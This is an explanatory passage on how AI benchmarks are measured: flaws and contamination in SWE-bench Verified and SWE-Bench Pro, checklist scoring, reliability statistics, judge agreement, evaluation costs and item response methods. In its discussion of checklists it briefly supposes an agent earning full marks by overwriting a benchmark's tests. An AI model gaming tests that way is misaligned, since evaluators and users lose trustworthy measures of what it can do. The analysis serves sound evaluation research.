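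SWE-bench Verified was checked more thoroughly than most benchmarks. It consists of 500 real bugs in open-source Python software. A model reads a description of each bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had vague descriptions and tests that rejected correct work. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from it and kept the 500 that passed. For over a year, AI companies routinely quoted SWE-bench Verified scores when they released a model.

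OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

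In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task was to make a program read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three faults. A further 5.1% had assorted other problems.

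The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be others among the tasks that nobody re-examined. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. The best models were already within three points of that.

The second problem was contamination, which means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data. This was always likely here, because the faults and their fixes are on public websites that AI companies use for training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes.

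OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, using up to 15 turns per task to draw out anything they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one task after seeing a snippet of its description, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID number to reproduce details of the problem and its solution, including line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

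This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI says that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but doesn't estimate the effect on the total. Tests that are too strict lower scores, while contamination and tests that are too weak raise them. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which weak tests let agents pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix, enough to put 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard in the wrong order. No fixed adjustment can correct published scores for these errors, because they differ from model to model.

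Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%, well below the 16.4% implied by OpenAI's audit. It also reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded the test environment, the software that gives models their tools, and the limits on how much text models could use. The scores therefore depended partly on the test setup as well as the models' coding ability.

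OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it as well. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

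An 80% pass rate is odd if 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least 10 of the 80 points must come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Others may have tests with hidden requirements that a model met through guessing or memory of the training data, although OpenAI found contamination to be rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified.

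### Keeping questions out of training data

A benchmark's makers can try to prevent contamination by hiding some of the questions. They can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. Hiding questions is safer, because a canary string relies on every developer to look for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on data their developers never see. Its first tests cover image analysis in three fields, including quantum science, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026).

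Keeping a benchmark's questions secret works only if people trust whoever holds them. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was meant to be a secret test of this kind. But Branford and Kraft point out that OpenAI had funded it, that neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI disclosed this until OpenAI announced its score, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. They don't show that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders had no way to check whether it did.

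Hiding the questions doesn't stop the best models' scores from bunching together. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed this bunching to a high or very high degree. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and already 42.9% among those less than two years old. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that a benchmark with bunched top scores isn't necessarily invalid and may still separate weak models from strong ones.

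### What a high checklist score means

A growing number of checklists cover benchmark quality. An early one, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), lists 46 good practices covering a benchmark's whole life and scores 24 benchmarks against them. Quality varied widely, and most of the benchmarks were hard to replicate and did not report statistical significance. Similarly, Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks in their much larger sample used statistical tests.

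NIST's guidance covers how to run tests rather than how to grade benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, with comments open until 31 March 2026. The guidance is voluntary and aims to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. The international network of AI evaluators has a narrower guide, NAAIMES (2026), which covers neither how to build an evaluation nor how to interpret the results, so a laboratory could follow it and still use a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

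Benchmark makers can satisfy many checklist items just by writing something down. A team that built another benchmark like BBQ could earn most of the available points by defining bias precisely, justifying its choice of questions, publishing its code and reporting error bars, but models would still score higher for spotting tricks. Some checklists include an item on whether an unrelated skill affects the scores, but a tick there doesn't show how thoroughly the team checked.

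A high average score on a checklist can also hide a serious flaw. Zhu and colleagues give a benchmark one point for each item it satisfies and average the points within each part of their checklist. One of the ten items on task validity is that agents must have no access to the answers. A benchmark that failed only that item would score 90% on task validity, even if an agent could get full marks by overwriting the tests.

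A low total is just as hard to interpret, because makers who never mention statistics may still have built a good test. Readers can often estimate the margin of error themselves from the number of questions. In the National Quality Forum's terms, missing information usually warrants a rating of "insufficient" rather than "low".

So a high checklist score is mainly evidence of good documentation, and only indirect evidence of validity. Good documentation is still valuable, because outsiders can find faults much faster when they have the questions, the code and a clear definition. To test a checklist directly, researchers would need to check whether benchmarks that score well on it predict performance in real work better than benchmarks that score badly. The repair of CVE-Bench comes closest, because the team used a checklist to find specific errors and measured how much each had distorted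 the results, but it covers only one benchmark.

Bean and colleagues suggest that a better use of their list is to publish the answers in full, with a reason for every item skipped, so that readers can judge whether a gap matters for their purpose. The most informative answers report an experiment that could have exposed a flaw in the benchmark. Makers can try fresh questions, or run a program that already has the correct solutions and check whether it gets full marks. The easiest experiment is to test an agent that does nothing, which would have revealed the fault in τ-bench before anyone published a score.

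## Reliability: how much of a score is noise

A benchmark with sound tasks and a sound scoring rule can still give a different score each time someone runs it. This variation matters if it is large compared with the differences between the systems being tested. Reliability measures the size of the variation relative to those differences.

### True score and error

Psychologists treat a test score as the sum of a true score T and an error E. T is the average score a system would get over endless repetitions of the test. It includes any systematic error, such as a model judge's bonus for long answers, so "true" doesn't mean valid.

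When errors are unrelated to true scores, the two variances add up. Reliability is the share of the total that comes from true scores:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Reliability is the variance of the models' true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It runs from 0, where the scores are all noise, to 1, where they contain none. Because it depends on the spread of the true scores, the same test can be reliable for one group of models and unreliable for another. On a 500-question test where models score around 80%, the error has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, or a variance of 3.2. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100/103.2, or 0.97. Among a few leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, it is 2.25/5.45, or 0.41.

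Nobody can observe T, so researchers estimate reliability by repeating some part of the measurement. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to do this and adapts them to language models. Inter-rater reliability compares different scorers of the same material. Test-retest reliability compares repeated tests, though for a language model the repeat could also involve retraining it from a different random start. Parallel-form reliability compares versions of a test that should be equivalent, such as the same questions under two differently worded instructions. Internal consistency compares the items with one another, for example by checking whether the odd-numbered questions lead to the same conclusion as the even-numbered ones. Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for this, is roughly the average over all such splits. A high alpha doesn't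 always indicate a good test, since a test made of copies of one question would be perfectly consistent.

### Where the noise comes from

A score depends on the system being tested, but also on which questions the test's makers chose, how the prompt is worded, randomness in the model's replies, the scorer, and the software that runs the test.

Small changes in wording and layout can have large effects on scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy. In another study, reordering the answer choices moved models by up to eight places in the rankings on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

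A language model's replies vary because it draws each token at random from a list of likely candidates. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluation results, warns that a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Many evaluators try to prevent this by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Even then, according to research that Messing cites, variation in the computing infrastructure caused accuracy to vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

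For agents, the software includes a harness, which supplies the instructions and tools and keeps the agent running. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The leaderboard's error bars reflect only repeated runs of those tasks, and 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other have error bars that don't overlap. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and harness, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs.

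Software can also hide noise. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked model judges to score the same answers three times and at first found almost perfect consistency. An intermediate server had saved the first reply and sent it back for 99.8% of the repeats.

### Is 82% better than 80%?

Suppose an older model gets 400 of 500 questions right and a newer one gets 410. If the two results were independent, the 2-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, by the same calculation used earlier for 90 against 80. The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −2.9 to +6.9 points, so the newer model could easily be worse.

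The calculation wastes information, though, because both models answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing them question by question, which removes the noise from questions that are hard or easy for both. If the models disagree on a share d of the n questions and the gap is g, the paired standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}}$$

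Suppose the two models disagree on 8% of the questions. The standard error falls to about 1.3 points and the interval narrows to between −0.5 and +4.5, which still includes zero. Of the 40 questions they disagree on, the newer model gets 25 right and the older one 15. A fair coin tossed 40 times would give a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. If the rates of success and disagreement stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero at about 770 questions with pairing and about 2,950 without it.

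Running the test again helps with some of this noise but not all of it. Let x be a model's chance of success on a given question. If testers ask each of n questions K times and average the results, Miller's analysis gives

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\overline{x(1-x)}}{K}\right)$$

where the bar means an average over questions. The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from chance in the replies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data noise and prediction noise.

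The mixture is quite different for the two chatbots described earlier that both score 70%. The steady one gets the same 350 questions right every time, while the erratic one has a 70% chance of getting each question right. After a single run, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the erratic chatbot's standard error to 0.65 points, but the steady chatbot's stays the same because its score could change only with different questions.

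The steady chatbot's score has no error if the claim is only about those 500 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which concerns all questions of that kind. Generalised accuracy has wider error bars and is usually what readers care about. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, describes two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. The questions about logical fallacies differed less, but models were less consistent on each one. An evaluator with money for more trials should therefore favour new questions for the table task, while repeating questions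 would help more on the fallacy task.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute for repeated runs. At a temperature of zero, a model that used to get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time will always get it right, and one it got right 40% of the time it will always get wrong. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this would triple the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score, because the model being tested then behaves differently from the one people use.

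All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. In the extreme case, where a model always gets every question in a group right or every one wrong, 500 questions in groups of five give a score no more precise than 100 independent questions would.

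### Splitting the variance

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with all the sources of noise together. It is classically used in school exams, where several raters mark several tasks by each student. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses this design with 30 students, two human raters and seven AI raters. The variance of the marks then has seven parts: students, tasks, raters, the three pairings of these, and a remainder. The pairings matter because a rater changes the ranking of students by being harsh to one of them, but not by being harsh to everybody.

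Researchers first run a G study, in which they collect enough data to estimate each part. They then run a D study, in which they calculate how reliable other designs would be, such as those with more tasks or fewer raters, without collecting new data.

Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 replies from four models, three model judges and five wordings of the judges' instructions. The judges called 94% of the replies safe and disagreed mainly about the rest. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular replies, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording. The choice of replies within each hazard category contributed 20.8%, while wording by itself and repeated runs contributed less than 0.5% each. Three judges are too few to estimate these shares precisely,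 but the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge Messing left out.

MMLU has an answer key and needs no judge, and the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance there. An evaluator with a larger budget should therefore buy more questions for MMLU and more judges for AILuminate. Collecting more data with a single judge also makes a result look more certain than it is. Messing simulated evaluations based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The target was the average verdict across three judges and five wordings. With one judge, one wording and 2,000 matches, the usual 95% interval contained the target only 78% of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed the interval around that one judge's opinion.

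Developers can also benefit from such noise. Chatbot Arena hosted 27 private variants of Meta's Llama 4 before its launch, and only the top scorer's result was published. If all 27 variants were equally good, the top score would still exceed their average by about two standard deviations of the noise, purely by chance.

Messing's shares describe the error in an average score. Anand asks how well judges can tell systems apart, and puts AI systems in the place of the pupils. With one run per answer, reliability is

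$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_j}}$$

for n<sub>i</sub> questions and n<sub>j</sub> judges. Here σ<sub>s</sub>² is the variance between systems, σ<sub>sj</sub>² reflects judges who favour particular systems, σ<sub>si</sub>² reflects questions that suit particular systems, and σ<sub>e</sub>² is the remainder.

More questions shrink the last two terms but don't reduce the judges' favouritism. Suppose the four variances are 4, 1, 30 and 30. One judge with 60 questions gives a reliability of 0.67, and 600 questions raise it to 0.78. With one judge, reliability can't exceed 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80, however many questions the evaluator adds. Two judges who both grade the same 120 questions reach 0.82 with 240 gradings instead of 600.

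Anand measured this ceiling with about 350,000 gradings on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three popular open-ended chat benchmarks and a set that Anand had screened for questions that separate systems well. Three of the nine judge models (a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate) were included to test the method, so the table also shows results for the six current judges alone.

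| Questions from | Ceiling with one judge, six current judges | Ceiling with one judge, all nine | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 questions, six current judges | Judges needed, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 | 5 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 0.706 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 | 1 | 2 |
| Screened set | 0.929 | 0.746 | 1 | 2 |

A reliability figure means little without a description of the judges, and how they give their verdicts matters at least as much as who they are. Anand's main experiment used a generic rubric. When the judges used MT-Bench's own instructions, 10-point scale and reference answers on matched material, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. In a smaller experiment, judges chose the better of two answers rather than scoring each one, and the ceiling on reliability rose to 0.986. But a system won 8.6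 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Repeating the comparisons wouldn't remove that bias, so evaluators have to show every pair in both orders.

Anand also compared the noise with published improvements. With a single judge and MT-Bench's full 80 questions, the smallest detectable difference was 0.54 points on the five-point scale. None of 17 published improvements on MT-Bench reached it, and their median was 0.17. That threshold comes from the nine-judge panel and the generic rubric, both of which raise it. It also assumes that a result should hold for other judges. A researcher who claims only that one named judge prefers the new model can use a smaller error bar, but that claim seems of little use to a buyer.

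### Agreement beyond chance

Few evaluators have the data for a full variance analysis. Most report only how often two scorers agree when marking the same answers, which can be very misleading.

Suppose a doctor and a model judge each mark 100 answers from a medical chatbot. Each passes 90 of them, and they agree on 90. If both had passed 90% at random without reading anything, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the answers. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

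$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. The counts show why 0.44 is the fairer summary. Both scorers pass 85 answers, both fail 5, and they split on 10. Of the ten answers the doctor considers unsafe, the judge catches five.

The same 90% agreement can also be a good result. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of robots' social behaviour around people, reports that its model judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 90% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.8. The formula gives 0.8 when the judge and the annotator majority each pass half of the answers, because chance agreement is then only 50%. Kappa depends on the pass rate as well as the scorers' skill, so readers need to see the pass rate alongside kappa.

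Cohen's kappa works only for a fixed pair of scorers and unordered categories. Caban sets out which statistic suits which design:

| Design | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Two fixed scorers, unordered categories such as pass and fail | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more scorers, the same number for every answer, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ordered ratings such as 1 to 5, missing ratings, or a varying number of scorers | Krippendorff's alpha |
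| Two fixed scorers, continuous scores | Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement |

Fleiss' kappa can be used when the scorers change from one answer to the next, as they do in a pool of crowdworkers. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can treat scores of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than scores of 4 and 5, while ordinary kappa treats the two alike. The intraclass correlation in the table is also lowered by a constant offset between scorers. If a judge gives every answer ten points more than the doctor does, their ordinary correlation is perfect even though they never give the same score.

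Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement. Caban and three language models each classified the papers on this point, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834, so the count is reliable. It isn't an estimate for the whole field, because Caban picked the papers to cover different kinds of failure, and five of them contained no ratings whose agreement they could have reported. Caban's broader finding, that about 80% of the papers used a wrong, incomplete or missing statistic, is less certain, because the four coders' figures ranged from 61% to 84%.

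Some of the 26 papers mark answers with a fixed program, so they have no second scorer to compare. Such a program gives the same answer the same score every time, but that score can still be wrong. In a study by Gurram that Caban cites, a program that searched for matching text agreed with human annotators hardly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.049. The kappa was 0.567 for a single model judge, 0.432 for a panel of three models, and 0.835 between two people.

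Human graders can be unreliable too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), which proposes exams in which students talk to an AI, reviews the evidence. In 1912 and 1913, Starch and Elliott found that teachers' marks for identical exam papers were dozens of points apart. More recently, 28 graders of programming work had almost no agreement beyond chance despite sharing a rubric, and were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. So if a model judge disagrees with one human grader, the human may be the noisier of the two. To find out, evaluators need at least two people to grade each answer.

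High agreement among judges shows only that one source of noise is small. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of the alien creatures that models invent, reports an alpha of 0.913 among its three model judges. Yet rewording the prompt changed the scores and part of the ranking. Agreement also varied by label, with an alpha of only 0.422 for labels describing the creatures' sense organs.

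### Noise in the test, or inconsistency in the model?

If rewording a question changes a model's score, the test or the model may be unreliable. Van der Wal and colleagues note that researchers often can't tell which.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if the model uses a synonym. It reports results for seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates. When a model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less across templates and the rankings became more alike. Some of that improvement could come from a judge too lenient to notice real differences, but Messing's work on MMLU contains a clear case of scoring that can exaggerate the effect of wording. Four wordings produced accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter,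 and as a result many replies ran on until the software cut them off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%, even though the models may have known the answers.

There is also evidence that models differ in how sensitive they are to small changes in a prompt. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how such changes alter the way the prompt's parts combine to produce a model's output. Across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower in larger models, in those with supervised fine-tuning (extra training on example answers), and in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Worked examples in the prompt also reduced it. A fault in the test alone wouldn't easily explain why sensitivity varies with a model's size and training.

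Humanity's First Exam sets out to measure inconsistency. The five best models scored 96–98% on a single try, but under the stricter rule they averaged about 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when Kelly and colleagues gave credit for at least one success in repeated tries, so the models could do the tasks but sometimes failed.

Part of that drop is simple arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent tries gets all four right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The 86% therefore measures the best models' consistency on the kind of question models are known to get wrong, and they are probably more consistent on everyday easy questions.

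Whether to count inconsistency as error depends on whether users would run into it. Patients describe the same symptoms in many different ways, so if a medical chatbot's advice changes with the phrasing, that inconsistency is a property of the chatbot, and averaging over phrasings would hide it. A company that sends every invoice through one fixed prompt can treat differences between prompts as noise from the tester's choice of wording. Users never encounter a benchmark's answer-matching program, so any inconsistency it introduces is error.

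Randomness in a chatbot's replies is both part of what a test measures and a source of noise in the score. A chatbot that recognises a stroke in 95% of attempts has a real failure rate of 5%, but whether it fails on a single attempt is luck, so measuring consistency takes many attempts. Even over 30 attempts, this chatbot would make no mistakes about 21% of the time and look perfectly dependable. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot misses fewer than one stroke in a hundred, testers need about 300 attempts in a row without a miss.

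## Feasibility: what a measurement costs and what puts it out of reach

Three hundred attempts without a missed stroke cost very little if a program can mark the replies. If a doctor has to spend ten minutes on each one, they take 50 hours. Whether evaluators can carry out a measurement depends on six things:

- money;
- computing power, which testers usually rent by paying a developer for each token;
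- time;
- expert labour, to write the tasks, attempt them or mark the answers;
- access to the system, including unreleased versions and records that only the developer holds;
- legal and security permission, for example to send patients' messages to an outside company.

Money can buy computing power and some labour, but often not access. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic let METR see internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR was able to carry out the assessment, but readers can't check most of it.

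Even a commercially available model can be hard to test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replaced a model without notice and kept the same name. METR keeps some of its tasks private, so it can test an open model only through a provider that promises not to store the data.

### The cost of building a test and the cost of running it

The total cost of a test is roughly

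$$C = B + M\,(L + nKc)$$

where B is the cost of building it, M is the number of systems tested, L is the labour of setting up and checking each one, n is the number of tasks, K is the number of trials per task, and c is the cost of one trial. If a test costs $100,000 to build and $800 to run, each result costs $20,800 when five systems take it and $1,300 when 200 do. A short useful life therefore makes a test expensive. SWE-Bench Pro, on which scores rose so quickly, had little time to spread its building costs.

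The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows how much money and time it can take to evaluate agents. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks, which took 21,730 attempts and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 an attempt. Before they built shared software, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take several more. Spreading the work over hundreds of rented machines cut the running time to hours. They had to discard the results of one τ-bench agent, which had been expensive to run, because they found from the logs that leaked data had invalidated them.

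Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, lists what individual runs on the leaderboard cost in fees to model providers:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Highest cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, reduced version | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research papers) | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA (questions that need web research) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
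| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 |

The medians add up to $790 for a single run of everything. Six runs, to average out some of the randomness in an agent's behaviour, would cost about $4,700. These figures exclude staff costs and come from models released by 2025, so they indicate scale rather than current prices. The choice of model affects the cost most. On SWE-bench, the cost of one task ranged from $0.08 to $32. The software around the model also affects the cost. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that, on a different leaderboard, one pass through all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars.

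Prices change often, so evaluators who report costs need to calculate them from a fixed set of prices. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of scientific research tasks, uses a frozen copy of a price list to convert each agent's recorded model use into dollars. The costs of an agent tested in March and one tested in September therefore remain comparable even if a provider halves its prices in between.

### What precision costs

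Suppose two models answer shares p₁ and p₂ of the questions correctly. To estimate the gap between them to within a margin m either way, at the usual 95% level, testers need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{m^2}$$

questions if the two sets of results are independent. Because m is squared, halving the margin takes four times as many questions. For the earlier comparison of 82% with 80%, 500 questions give a margin of about 5 points, while a margin of 1 point takes about 11,800. Pairing the models' answers brings this down to about 3,100 if they disagree on 8% of the questions.

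A laboratory can run 11,800 multiple-choice questions without much trouble. Agent tasks are more expensive, with a median cost of $3.26 each on the leaderboard's SWE-bench runs. At that rate, 11,800 tasks would cost about $38,000 per agent, compared with $1,630 for 500. Someone would also have to write the tasks first. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89, so the difference between two agents that score around 80% has a margin of error of about 11.5 points, unless testers pair the results by task.

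### Shorter tests

The sample-size formula treats all questions alike, but some are worth much more than others. If every model gets a question right, asking it costs money and doesn't help to separate them. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives each question its own curve. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a system with ability θ answers a question correctly is

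$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%. One unit of ability above that raises it to 73% if a is 1 and to 88% if a is 2.

The amount a question reveals about ability, its information, is

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a equal to 1, a question that a model has an even chance of answering contributes 0.25, while one it has a 95% chance of answering contributes 0.0475. Getting the standard error down to 0.2 would take 100 questions of the first kind or about 526 of the second.

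Adaptive tests use this directly. The software asks a question of medium difficulty, estimates the model's ability from the answer, picks the unused question with the most information at that estimate, and repeats until the standard error is small enough. A strong model soon stops getting easy questions. But testers have to estimate every question's a and b beforehand from earlier models' answers, and two models may get few questions in common, which rules out most question-by-question comparison. Adaptive testing can also slow down agent evaluations, because testers save weeks by running hundreds of tasks at once, and an adaptive test has to wait for the result of one task or batch before choosing the next.

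Choosing one small set of tasks in advance and giving it to every system is simpler. Researchers had already shown that a few hundred well-chosen questions can replace thousands on tests of language models. Ndzomga similarly reduced eight agent benchmarks by keeping only the tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% among earlier agents, which removed 44–70% of the tasks.

To see how the cuts affected results, Ndzomga hid some agents, chose tasks using the rest, and compared the hidden agents' results on the short and full tests. Rankings held up well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 between short and full tests under the best selection method for each kind of trial. Predicted scores were much less dependable. They explained 90% of the variance in full scores when one agent was hidden at a time, but 65% when all the agents built on a particular harness were hidden together. On Online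 Mind2Web, predictions for an unfamiliar harness were worse than guessing the average score for every agent.

Ndzomga argues that most users only need the ranking. This is true of someone choosing between products, but in the hardest trials even the best methods for shortening a test put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order (19 of the 190 pairs among 20 agents). Those are probably the close pairs that a buyer is most likely to be deciding between. A health service that requires 90% safe advice needs more than the ranking, because a short test that preserves only the order can't show whether any chatbot has reached 90%.

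These methods work badly when a new system's strengths differ from those of the systems used for calibration. An item response model with one ability assumes that systems which do well on one task tend to do well on the others. The average correlation between tasks was 0.30 on Terminal-Bench but only 0.03 on Online Mind2Web, which may explain why score predictions for the latter failed so badly. The selected tasks also become outdated, because tasks that half of last year's agents solved may be easy for nearly all of this year's. Ndzomga therefore recommends going back to the full benchmark after a major advance. SciCode had only four tasks in the middle range, too few to use. A new benchmark has no earlier results to calibrate with, so its first users have to run all of it.

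*EarlyEval* keeps all the tasks and saves money by stopping runs early. During each run, it predicts whether the agent will succeed and stops once its confidence in the prediction is high enough. On three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, this substantially reduced the number of steps while keeping pass rates and rankings close to those from full runs. The predictor could wrongly predict failure for an agent that often recovers from a bad start, since it was trained on agents that may not have done so.

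The cheapest method runs no new tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI combined existing results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, using an S-shaped curve like the one above but with a whole benchmark in place of a question. Each model gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The paper uses the results to track progress over many years, which no single benchmark could do because models go so quickly from failing it to getting nearly everything right. Epoch AI accepts that a single number oversimplifies and that the method has the faults of the benchmarks it combines. The method also depends on other people continuing to pay for those benchmarks.

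### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure avoids the question of what a "difficulty of 1.3" means by expressing difficulty in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, judged by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. For a task that takes an expert time t, the fitted chance of success is

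$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where h is the horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response curve with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

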